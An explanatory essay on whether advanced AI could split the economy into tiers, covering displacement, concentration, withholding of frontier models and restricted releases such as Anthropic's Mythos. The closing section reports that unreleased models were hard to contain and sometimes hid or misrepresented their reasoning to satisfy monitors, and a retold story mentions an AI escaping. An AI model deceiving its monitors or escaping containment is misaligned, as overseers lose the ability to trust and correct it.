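# Economic delamination: could advanced AI draw the most valuable intellectual work out of the human economy?

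## What does the delamination hypothesis claim?

Economic delamination is the hypothesis that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could split an economy into two tiers that exchange little with each other. In one tier, AI systems and their owners would do the most valuable intellectual work, meaning paid work that produces a solution, design, decision or text rather than a physical action. Examples include research, software, finance and business strategy. Most people would live in the other tier and would neither do this work nor earn from it. The term compares the economy to plywood, which delaminates when the glue between its sheets fails but the sheets stay whole, and the glue stands for the wages, purchases and sales that connect the two tiers.

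A pharmaceutical firm developing a heart drug employs chemists to design molecules, statisticians to work out how many patients a trial needs and whether its result is meaningful, and lawyers to draft the patent. The firm pays them well because few others can do their work, and they spend the money on houses, taxes, schools and medicines. Suppose an AI company ran the same programme, using its models to propose the molecules, plan the trial, analyse the results and write the patent application and the regulatory file. The company would still pay nurses, trial volunteers and tablet-press operators, and patients would still buy the pill. But the money that once went to chemists, statisticians and lawyers would go to the AI company's shareholders and its suppliers of chips and electricity. *AI Value Chain*, an industry survey on the blog of the company Shisa AI, lists drug discovery among the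 businesses that AI laboratories had already entered by mid-2026.

Four different things may be going on in that picture, and each can be true without the rest.

### Four claims

The simplest claim is *displacement*, meaning that AI does tasks that people used to be paid to do. If it is under way, the amount of chemical design or legal drafting should hold steady or grow while the number of people paid to do it, or their pay, falls. A fall in hiring alone is weak evidence, since a recession also causes one. Displacement can happen without secrecy or monopoly. *A Plausible AI Economic Scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world in which competition and low running costs make powerful AI so cheap that everyone carries a superintelligence in their pocket. A statistician could hardly make a living designing drug trials in that world, but anyone with a phone could design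 one. AI companies would earn thin margins, and the gains would go to whoever buys the drugs.

*Concentration* is a claim about income, not about tasks: a small number of owners, firms or countries receive most of what AI earns. The place to look for it is in accounts, in profit margins that stay high after rivals have appeared, or in tax returns that show the profits landing in one or two countries. It can happen with everybody still in work. Suppose one firm owns the only good diagnostic model and rents it to every hospital. Doctors treat more patients and keep their salaries, and the firm takes nearly all of the gain in fees. Low prices are no protection either, if the volume is large enough. As *AI Value Chain* reports, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in June 2026 that a few AI systems could absorb companies' professional knowledge and sell it back to them at commodity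 prices, with the returns going to a handful of providers. (Microsoft, it should be said, sells companies the means of building AI of their own.)

In both of those cases the AI is for sale. *Withholding* means that the owner of an AI system uses it privately and does not sell access, as in Max Tegmark's story of a company that hides its AI and sells only what the AI makes. The signs would be a widening gap between a company's internal models and the ones its customers can rent, and the company starting to compete with its customers. Financial trading is the clearest example. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* points out that when a second firm acquires the same trading edge, the edge becomes worth less in total and the two firms have to split it. A company with a model that predicts prices may therefore prefer to keep it private. But one such company need not put many analysts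 out of work or take a noticeable share of national income, and it still trades with people constantly.

*Separation* would mean that the AI tier trades mostly with itself rather than with people. AI-run firms would sell a growing share of their output to other AI-run firms, while households supplied a shrinking share of their revenue and wages made up a shrinking share of their spending. So far, machines have worked inside firms that people run. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how people and AI agents sort themselves into firms, argues that AI is new in that agents can coordinate directly with one another and form their own organisations. It also rates current models as still fairly poor at coordinating, and gives this as one reason why large gains in capability have changed the economy so little. Separation alone could look like AI-run firms that mine, refine and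 compute for one another on the sea floor. Nobody on land would lose a job to them, because nobody on land did that work, and nobody would gain a customer. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* suggests that, to people in such a future, superintelligence might seem never to have happened.

### Weak form, strong form and ordinary automation

The weak form of the hypothesis combines displacement with concentration, meaning that AI does the work and few people receive the income from it. The strong form adds withholding, separation, or both.

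These forms of the hypothesis differ in what people can still buy. Under the weak form, an unemployed chemist can rent the model that replaced her and start a small drug company with it, though so can everyone else, and the model's owner sets the rent. Under withholding, she can still buy drugs but can't rent the model to develop better ones. Under full separation, the AI tier has no particular reason to make drugs. A government that wanted to help her could tax sales and regulate prices under the weak form. This would be harder under withholding, which hides the model inside a company, and under full separation, which removes most of the transactions with people that the government could tax.

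Capable AI would not necessarily lead to either form. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe a technology that could make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable, which is close to the weak form. They also describe the opposite, in which AI tools lower the barriers to medicine, law, software and the skilled trades, so more people can do valuable work in them.

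The hypothesis describes something different from ordinary automation, in which a machine does a job more cheaply and people lose their work. Competition then lowers the product's price, which leaves buyers, including the displaced workers, with money to spend on other things, and the firms that make those things hire. In the long run this has created a great deal of work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that by 2018 three in five jobs were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the displaced workers may not get the new jobs, and hand-weavers' wages and employment fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread. The process can also stall. In Tawil's stylised example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but people do not eat more because the queue is shorter, and the shop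 has no new tasks to offer the cashiers.

Delamination would break the chain at more than one link. Concentration keeps some of the saving from reaching buyers, since an owner without serious rivals need not cut the price. Displacement, if it is broad enough, removes the other paid work people would have moved to. This second break is the new one, and the argument for it concerns which human abilities are left. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, observes that industrial machines took over manual tasks that people were never especially good at, so workers could climb a "cognitive ladder" to tasks that needed intelligence. AI takes over the tasks higher up that ladder. *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions* argues that mechanisation left horses technologically unemployed but spared people, who had minds as well as muscles, and that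 as AI takes on cognitive work it will eventually take the new jobs too.

That argument holds only if AI learns new kinds of work about as fast as the economy invents them, including care, construction and other physical or social work as well as office work. Most of the public debate about AI and jobs is over whether it will. Tawil divides the participants into the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within roughly a decade, the "patient", who expect slow change over several decades or longer, and the "excited", who expect AI to create more work than it removes. They disagree about displacement and what makes up for it, which is a separate question from who profits from AI. The alarmed could be right about jobs even if AI is nearly free to everyone, and the excited could be right even if a single company collects the profits.

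### Wages, rents and comparative advantage

People receive income mainly as wages for their work and as returns on capital they own, such as land, factories, shares in companies and, lately, data centres. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs as well as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour makes the non-human means of production more important relative to the human ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) likewise argues that money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers.

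Economists measure the division with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If *w* is the average hourly wage, *L* the number of hours worked and *Y* national income, the labour share is *wL/Y*. The labour share can fall even while pay rises. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's income of 100. If AI doubles the income to 200 and workers then receive 80, the labour share drops from 60 percent to 40 percent, but workers are a third better off. Evidence of concentration is therefore not enough to show that anyone has become poorer, though some forecasts of catastrophe rely on that inference.

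A worker's wage depends on more than how useful the work is. A firm will pay for one more hour of a chemist's time up to what that hour adds to its revenue. When chemists are scarce, the extra hour goes to a promising molecule and adds a lot, but when they are plentiful, others have already tried the promising molecules and the hour goes to the fortieth-best idea. Chemistry as a whole may be as valuable as ever, but each chemist's pay follows the value of the last hour. An AI system that can do a chemist's work in a million copies would therefore affect chemists' wages as a million new chemists would.

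The same reasoning applies to whole kinds of work. In UVA Darden's *The AI Takeoff and Future of Work*, the economist Anton Korinek recalls that cognitive labour became more valuable in the twentieth century because machines had taken over so much physical labour. On this view, automating all cognitive labour would reverse the pattern. Physical labour would become the scarce input and its pay would rise. That would give companies a huge incentive to improve robots, which would then compete with workers such as plumbers.

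Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. A patent lawyer who earns $600,000 a year but would stay in the job for $200,000 receives $400,000 of rent. Rents usually come from scarcity or market power, and they make up part of the income in many of the best-paid professions. This is why displacement and concentration so easily occur together. If a model can do the lawyer's work, the $400,000 will go to someone else. Clients would receive it through lower fees if AI companies competed, but a monopolist would keep it.

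The standard reason for thinking that people will always have something to sell is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is larger in some tasks than in others. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can design 1,000 molecules or write 100 safety reports, and a person can design one molecule or write one report. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten molecules for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the person writes reports and the AI's owner pays for each with something worth more than one molecule and less than ten.

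The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it implies less than people often think. Suppose an AI can write a report in 36 seconds that would take a person an hour. If the AI's computing time costs $2 an hour, the report costs two cents, and nobody will pay the person more than that for an hour's work. If computing time is so scarce that it costs $10,000 an hour, the same report is worth up to $100. The person can find a trade in both cases, but could live on the pay only in the second. The principle also assumes that people's skills are fixed. Carvalho doubts this, because people who expect to lose to AI may put less effort into learning and have fewer successful people to learn from, and so become less productive even at the tasks that comparative advantage would have left them.

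### From Economics 2.0 to the AI black hole

The idea of an economy that people cannot enter appeared in fiction before economists studied it. Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), which follows one family through a century of accelerating technology, calls it Economics 2.0. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) explains that the novel's Economics 1.0 is ordinary human-scale economics. By the eighth decade of the century, "superior deterministic resource allocation algorithms" have made capitalism obsolete. The new system replaces money with an elaborate framework built on the desires and subjective experiences of each party to a deal, an idea that the blog essay *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) calls the funniest in the book.

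People in the novel are unable to take part in Economics 2.0, though nobody bars them from it. Some have uploaded their minds to computers, expecting a boom, and have found their labour to be "a permanently deflating commodity". Under capitalism, the usual advice to such workers is to invest wisely or retrain, but even knowing how to invest is now beyond an unaided human mind, and as one character remarks, "You can't retrain as a seagull". People can add enough machinery to their minds to compete, but they then cease to be conscious in any recognisable sense. Stross thus describes how separation could happen without any withholding. The novel is satire, not a forecast, but the argument about the cognitive ladder depends on the same gap in ability.

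In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion through small, sensible steps. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother who uses one of the cars wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running program, and each decision raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing but no longer serves any human purpose. In the simplest version, a steel company buys only mining robots and sells only steel, a robot company buys only steel and sells only mining robots,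 and the two expand forever without any outside customers.

Alexander then argues against himself. The first companies must sell to people, the next ones must sell to those companies, and so on, so every supply chain ends in a human customer. Likewise, however many funds own one another, people should remain the "stockholders of last resort" (he adds, in brackets, "is this right?"). A closed loop could arise only by accident, or by drift if each of a hundred layers of companies served the layer below it slightly wrongly. He concludes that he does not expect the future to look like this. His objection is a good one against separation, but it does not rule out concentration, because the stockholders of last resort might be a few thousand people, and an economy that faithfully served them would satisfy every step of his argument. As a remedy, he hopes that governments and charities would give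 each citizen some shares, but he does not predict that they will.

Carvalho worries more about "who controls those who control the AI" than about AI escaping control. In his scenario, governments that are anxious about China and desperate for growth exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and give them money and security. The companies then grow into what he calls an AI black hole, a parallel economy that absorbs much of the ordinary one. One way they do this is vertical integration. State backing lets them borrow cheaply, and they buy up land, power supply, chip makers and the firms that apply AI. The other is what economists call hold-up. A customer dismisses its staff and rebuilds its operations around an AI model, and the supplier, knowing that the customer can no longer go back, raises the price until it has most of the profit. Hold-up requires the AI company to keep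 selling, but suppliers could also threaten to cut off a company or country that displeases them.

Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, a bad outcome that is possible but unlikely. He says the black hole depends on advanced AI staying expensive to build or hard to copy. The release in January 2025 of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone could download, made him think it markedly more likely that advanced AI will be cheap and easy to copy. In that case the black hole would probably not form, and profits might go to companies that build applications on cheap models, much as the internet enriched Google and Amazon rather than the makers of network equipment. He also sees a political danger that cheap models would not remove. Owners have paid for schools and hospitals, and put up with democracy, partly because they needed workers and feared strikes. With advanced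 AI they would no longer need workers, whether the AI came from one company or fifty.

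## Why might an AI company use its best systems itself instead of selling access?

Carvalho's AI black hole could grow even if AI companies kept selling to anyone who paid, whereas withholding means turning customers away. A frontier laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, usually sells access by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model from their own software and pay by the amount of text processed. But the company is free to run the same model on the same chips itself to trade shares, design drugs or write software. If that earned more than selling access, the company might withhold its best models for profit, without any wish to shut people out.

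### Dividing a fixed stock of compute

In any one year, a company has a limited amount of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and chips serving customers can't also work on its own projects. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes how Microsoft ran into this limit. Growth at Azure, its cloud business, fell short of investors' expectations although customers wanted more. Amy Hood, the finance chief, explained that Microsoft had allocated compute first to its own Copilot assistants, then to its researchers, and had rented out the rest. Azure's growth would have passed 40 percent, she said, if it had received all the newest AI chips, but Microsoft's own products earn higher margins.

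The choice is an allocation problem. Let *C* be the company's stock of compute and *x* the part it keeps for its own projects. Customers pay a price *p* for each unit, and each unit sold also does the company some harm, *s*. The company starts with its best internal project and works down the list, so the return on one more unit kept, *m(x)*, falls as *x* grows. It should keep compute up to the point where

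*m(x) = p − s*

and sell the rest. Chips and electricity cost the same either way, so they drop out.

The harm *s* is larger for AI than for most products because customers can copy much of a model by training a weaker one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Stratechery argues that such copies undercut a laboratory's prices and that the people who run them compete with it for scarce chips. Honest customers can also become rivals. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* points out that the coding tool Cursor offers programmers frontier models, records which suggested changes they prefer, and trains its own models on those records.

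Invented numbers show how the rule works. A company has 100 units of compute. Customers pay $40 million a year for each unit, but each unit sold costs the company $5 million in business lost to copies and new rivals, so it nets $35 million. The best internal project returns $50 million on its first unit, and each further unit returns $0.5 million less than the one before. The company keeps 30 units, sells 70 and earns about $3.7 billion, whereas keeping everything would earn it $2.5 billion. Then it trains a better model, which adds $40 million to the return on every unit it uses itself.

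| Invented case | Internal return, first unit to last | Net return from selling a unit | Units kept | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | $50m falling to $0 | $35m | 30 | 70 |
| Better model, customers pay no more | $90m falling to $40m | $35m | 100 | 0 |
| Better model, customers pay $40m more | $90m falling to $40m | $75m | 30 | 70 |

Greater capability alone gives a company no reason to stop selling access to its models. If customers can use a better model as well as the company can, they bid up the price and the company sells as much access as before. It stops selling only if the new model is worth much more to the company than to anyone else, or if selling becomes much more harmful.

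Withholding would bring about the strong form of delamination only if *m(C)* were greater than *p − s*, meaning that even the least useful unit of compute earned more inside the company than a customer would pay for it. The example makes this look easier than it is because every customer in it pays the same price. In a real market, a few customers would pay far more than the rest, and the company would have to turn them away too. The inequality would also have to hold at most of the leading laboratories, and keep holding as they bought more chips and moved on to less valuable projects.

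However, some of the harm from selling access comes from the release itself and hardly grows with the amount sold, since a rival that has already collected 16 million answers gains little from another million. If all the harm were of this kind, the company would gain $1.6 billion a year by selling with the current model, before counting the harm. It would sell nothing if the harm from release exceeded that amount.

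AI companies already use much of their compute themselves. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute bill went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. This internal use does not yet amount to withholding, because the research has so far earned money mainly through sales of the next model. Anthropic's sales also look very profitable, with over $16 billion in revenue from less than $3 billion of compute. That average doesn't show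 what an additional chip would earn, which is what matters when a company decides whether to sell access, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies meter their sales, is growing much faster than supply.

Research is also the internal project whose returns are least certain to diminish, because a better model can help build the next one, which makes every later unit of compute more valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that using AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. ITPro reports in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* that OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day on average, and some use more than $7,000. If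 using its best model internally ever becomes worth more to a laboratory than customers will pay for access, that internal use may well be research.

### The Omega team

Selling access would make no sense for the company in the story that opens *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark. Nautilus printed a version of the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, a group inside a technology company, the Omega team, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus is good at programming AI systems, and over a single Friday it redesigns itself repeatedly. That night the team uses it to do tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. The Omegas earn more than two dollars from the tasks for every dollar they spend on renting Amazon's computers, and the customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day.

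Returns diminish even here, because at about $1 million a day the Omegas have taken as much of this work as they can without attracting attention. They consider the stock market but reject it, partly because of new regulations but mainly because their own products would earn much more. The fuller text that Alan D. Thompson (2023) reproduces in *AGI achieved internally* gives the general principle that the owner of the first superintelligence should invest in its own companies rather than in other people's. Computer games look best until a security specialist warns that Prometheus could escape through them. The team settles on animated series, with the first episode free and later ones sold for 49 cents each. Within three months the new media company takes in over $100 million a day.

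The Omegas never consider what to charge for API access, and they don't need to. They believe that any powerful government that learned of Prometheus would try to steal it, so the harm from selling access is almost unlimited. They also have no rival, so they can take as long as they like over each industry. Real AI labs, by contrast, have several competitors watching them and customers who would notice if the service stopped.

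The Omegas work in secret, but they depend on people. They sell to millions of viewers, and they hire screenwriters as cover, engineers to build data centres, and scientists to test ideas from reports. The scientists believe colleagues at other sites wrote these reports, but Prometheus did the hardest thinking in them. The scientists' job is to understand that thinking and build what the reports describe.

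### Advantages that shrink when shared

In May 2026, Marcus Abramovitch, a former quantitative trader, argued in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* that AI labs will eventually have to make a profit, but that they can't cut research without falling behind and can't charge much more because customers switch easily and cheaper copies soon appear. He expects them to run their own businesses instead, and trading is his main example. By his figures, the trading industry earns about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue, roughly six times Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half rate.

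Replying to a reader, Abramovitch gives an example of what a trader loses when a second one acquires the same edge. Bitcoin costs 1 percent more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million a year changes hands there, so a trader who spots the gap can make $1 million a year. If he tells a second trader, the two compete and the gap narrows to perhaps 0.5 percent. Together they now make $500,000, or $250,000 each if they split it evenly. The first trader has lost $750,000 by sharing and the second has gained only $250,000, so no price for the information would satisfy both. Abramovitch generalizes that an advantage worth *V* to one firm is worth *V/n* in total to *n* firms, which leaves each of them with *V/n²*. He asserts this rule without measurements, but the case for secrecy holds whenever two users together earn less than one would earn alone.

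Exclusive use pays most in contests, where one firm's success comes at another's expense. Trading is the purest case, and its profits arrive within days, before rivals have caught up. Drug discovery is partly a contest, because only the first company to claim a molecule gets the patent. The drug takes years to reach patients, but the patent also lasts for years, so a laboratory with a lead of only a few months could claim the most promising molecules and keep them after its lead had gone. The race to build better AI is another contest. In contrast, one hospital's use of a model that reads X-rays takes nothing from another hospital, and the owner can charge both. Teaching, bookkeeping, most medicine and most legal advice are hardly contests, so withholding a model from those fields would mainly lose sales.

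Abramovitch does not expect laboratories to stop selling altogether. He suggests they could offer the public their second-best models, or models without the abilities that matter for trading. Withholding the best model would then be cheaper than in the simple economic model. He guesses that a company can charge perhaps 20 percent more for a new version than for the one before. If the best model sells for $40 million a unit, as above, the previous one would sell for about $33 million. Rivals may already have learned what they can from the older model, so selling it would do little further harm. The company would give up a net $35 million from the best model and receive $33 million from the older one, and a modest trading profit would more than cover the difference.

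But a 20 percent price gap suggests that most customers lose little by using the older model. If the withheld model were so much better that people without it dropped out of valuable work, customers would offer far more than 20 percent extra for it, and the company would again lose a lot of money by withholding it. Abramovitch's argument is most convincing for a model that is only slightly better at most things but much better at one contest.

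### What outsiders bring

A reader of the essay asked why AI companies should be different from shopping centres, which lease units to shops instead of selling clothes themselves, or airports, which leave the coffee to coffee companies. Abramovitch replied that specialisation has benefits, that most shops have thin margins or small markets, and that the landlord already collects most of the profit in rent because the location is the scarce resource. He claimed only that a few extremely profitable businesses are exceptions. This is a large concession, since in most industries an AI company could likewise take its share through the price and leave the work to others. However, AI companies differ from landlords in that their customers can copy the product, and they also find it hard to tell which customers would pay more.

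A business also needs more than intelligence. A firm that develops heart drugs has patient records, licences, factories and a sales force that doctors know. An AI company replacing that firm would have to build these things, buy them or share the profit with whoever owned them, and each option lowers the return on using its systems itself. Another reader doubted that the executives and boards of AI companies had the skills to run a pharmaceutical business, and expected them to enter software first, where they already know the work. Abramovitch answered that an AI company can hire the people it lacks. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably employ more former quantitative traders than any trading firm does, and that either could set up a trading business that earned $1 billion or more after expenses in under a year.

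He knows trading well, but it is the easiest business for an AI company to enter, since it needs no factory and no patients. Even there, he agrees that current models can't trade unsupervised, because better-informed traders quickly take advantage of any badly priced offer. He expects them to be useful for reading company reports and for trading in markets too small to interest a human. A market in Chile with $10,000 of trading a day might yield 1 percent, or $100, for $20 of tokens. That is an excellent return, but the company would need more than 30,000 such markets to make $1 billion a year.

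Outsiders' assets protect them only as long as an AI company can't reproduce or buy those assets at a reasonable price. Factories and licences are hard to reproduce, but knowledge of how a trade works is easier, particularly if customers type it into the model every day.

### Narrow leads and near-equal rivals

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026) that keeping the best AI in-house makes most sense for a company with a narrow lead. He put OpenAI and Anthropic in this position. A company that is far ahead can sell access at a large markup, because its customers have nowhere else to go. If several companies are level, model prices fall and the profits go to whoever builds the best products with the models. A company with a narrow lead will soon be competing on products anyway, so it may do best to keep its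 newest model for a while and build products that its competitors can't yet match.

Tegmark's Omegas sell no access despite their enormous lead, which seems to contradict Kantrowitz, but the two writers make different assumptions about what customers can contribute. Kantrowitz assumes that outside firms can still do things with a model that its maker can't, so the maker gains by renting it to them. The Omegas' AI, Prometheus, can do almost everything itself, and outside firms have nothing to add. The longer a company's lead, the more its decision to sell access depends on whether outside firms can still contribute something it lacks.

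When a company's lead is narrow, competition is the main obstacle to keeping its best model to itself. Suppose three companies have models of about equal quality and one stops selling access. Its customers move to the other two, and it loses sales without gaining an exclusive advantage, because anyone can still rent a model nearly as good. All three would have to stop selling at once to keep the advantage from outsiders, and each would then be tempted to sell to the customers left without a supplier at a very high price. Kantrowitz himself counts five to seven companies that may soon be at the top. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are about four months behind.

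Kantrowitz's argument therefore works only if a company can turn a few months' lead into a lasting advantage, such as a product whose users stay. A reader of Abramovitch's essay doubted that even a year's head start would let a laboratory get so far ahead in another business that nobody would ever catch it. AI companies haven't managed that in AI development, which is their speciality.

Kantrowitz also concedes that hoarding would probably destroy a company's API revenue, which would be awkward for a company about to sell shares. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to pay for computing capacity years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. That cash would cover about seven years of compute at the rate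 of early 2026, but only a sixth of what the company has agreed to buy. Anthropic could afford to withhold one model for a few months, but to withhold all of its models for years, it would need internal businesses that brought in nearly as much money as its customers do, and nearly as promptly.

If demand collapsed, these commitments would instead push the company toward using its systems itself. It would have to pay for the chips whether or not anyone rented them, and the price it could charge outsiders would fall, so internal projects that had not been worth the compute would become worthwhile. A company could therefore start withholding access when its business is weak as well as when it is strong.

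OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that he wanted to put AI in everyone's hands and that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". But OpenAI has a commercial reason to say this while its rivals are nearly equal, so the statement is weak evidence of what it would do if they fell behind.

### Selling products and competing with customers

Selling finished products is a middle course between renting out a model and keeping it. Anthropic makes Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Design. OpenAI has put its programming tool, Codex, inside ChatGPT. Stratechery reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was also forming a company to deploy AI, and that other laboratories were close to doing the same.

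Ordinary people can still buy a finished product, and its maker still depends on their money, but the maker decides what the product is for. The unemployed chemist could buy a laboratory's drug-design program, but she could not use it to build a service that nobody at the laboratory had thought of.

Most laboratories sell both access to their models and products built on them, which puts them in competition with their own customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes this as a conflict of interest. A supplier that controls something its customers need, and also uses it to compete with them, has a reason to give them worse service or none. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple have all faced complaints about this from merchants or software developers who depend on them.

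AI companies' contracts let them restrict access by competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, and Google and OpenAI forbid them to develop competing models. Brookings lists three occasions on which Anthropic cut off access: to Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, in 2025; to OpenAI itself in August of that year; and to Elon Musk's xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor, in January 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer said of the Windsurf case that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is a reasonable position to take toward a main rival, but Anthropic was also promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the programmers Windsurf wanted as customers.

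An AI company can compete with a customer and still keep it, as Anthropic did with Cursor. Cursor had built its product largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched a direct competitor, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70 percent of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares. Brookings argues that cutting off a customer works only if the customer has nowhere else to go, and in early 2026 a coding company that lost Claude could switch to equally capable models from OpenAI or Google, or to cheap Chinese open-weight ones. These alternatives offer limited protection, because OpenAI and Google are also building business products and could exclude the same customers.

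The conflict can also reinforce itself. A customer that expects its supplier to become a competitor will be reluctant to share valuable data with it or rebuild operations around its model, and will pay less for access. This lowers *p*, so more of the compute earns its best return inside the laboratory.

American competition law offers customers little help, because even a monopolist can often lawfully refuse to deal with a rival. Brookings favours a rule, proposed by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that would ban unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. Such a rule might have helped Windsurf. It would do much less if a company sold its model to nobody, because no customer could complain that another had been treated better.

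## Are AI laboratories already keeping their strongest systems and results to themselves?

*The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) notes that in late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $40 per million output tokens for their newest public models. Each company also had stronger models that nobody outside could rent at any price. Some gap is unavoidable, because a company has to test a model after training it and before selling access. The gap becomes withholding if the company keeps using the model itself with no definite plan to sell access.

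### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Its stated reason, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers found them.

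Everyone else waited nine weeks for a comparable model, until Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model by distillation, an older and weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Vetted security organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed. When Axios reported the launch in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had no clear timeline for letting more people use Mythos 5. OpenAI had a similar arrangement for its own models with hacking skills.

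Anthropic still offers a restricted model alongside a public one. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current restricted model is again the same as the public Fable 5.2 except for the safeguards, and security teams and life scientists can apply to use it. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6 percent and the restricted version 75.3 percent, so customers whose work lies outside the blocked subjects lose very little by using the public version.

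The US government also helped decide who could use these models. *The Price of Entry to the Frontier*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), recounts that a US Commerce Department export order in mid-June required checks on foreign users, and that Fable 5 was unavailable outside the United States until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners before offering them to the public.

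Safety explains most of Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos. The flaws that Anthropic described in detail were real, and the software's maintainers have fixed them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and began general sales once it had safeguards. A company hoping to profit from exclusive use would be very unlikely to give the model to Google, a direct rival, even just for security work.

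But Anthropic may not have had the chips to serve everyone in April. Mythos Preview cost its partners $125 per million output tokens after their free credits ran out, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Even in June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and said that its return would depend on capacity. No public evidence shows how much limited capacity influenced the original decision. Anthropic's motive for blocking distillation is also unclear. It says it worries that someone could release a copy without safeguards, but copies also take its customers, so it would have reason to block distillation even if it cared only about revenue.

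### The models inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Project Glasswing restricted a few abilities, and Anthropic named the organisations that helped to launch it. Much less is public about the models that Mills (2026) described in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told her that both had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Mills reported that the models were difficult to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

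Here the companies were withholding whole models from everyone outside. Mills does not report when they finished training the models, so the delay could have been a few weeks of ordinary testing or much longer. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Neither statement included a date or a test that a model would have to pass before release.

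The employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which suggests they saw commercial pressure as a reason to release the models rather than hoard them. This is fairly good evidence against a purely commercial explanation for withholding them, though the sources are anonymous and the most alarmed people may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter.

Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills writes that some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. That would be withholding in the full sense, even if everyone who chose it cared only about safety, because other firms would lose just as much as if the owner had kept the model for profit.

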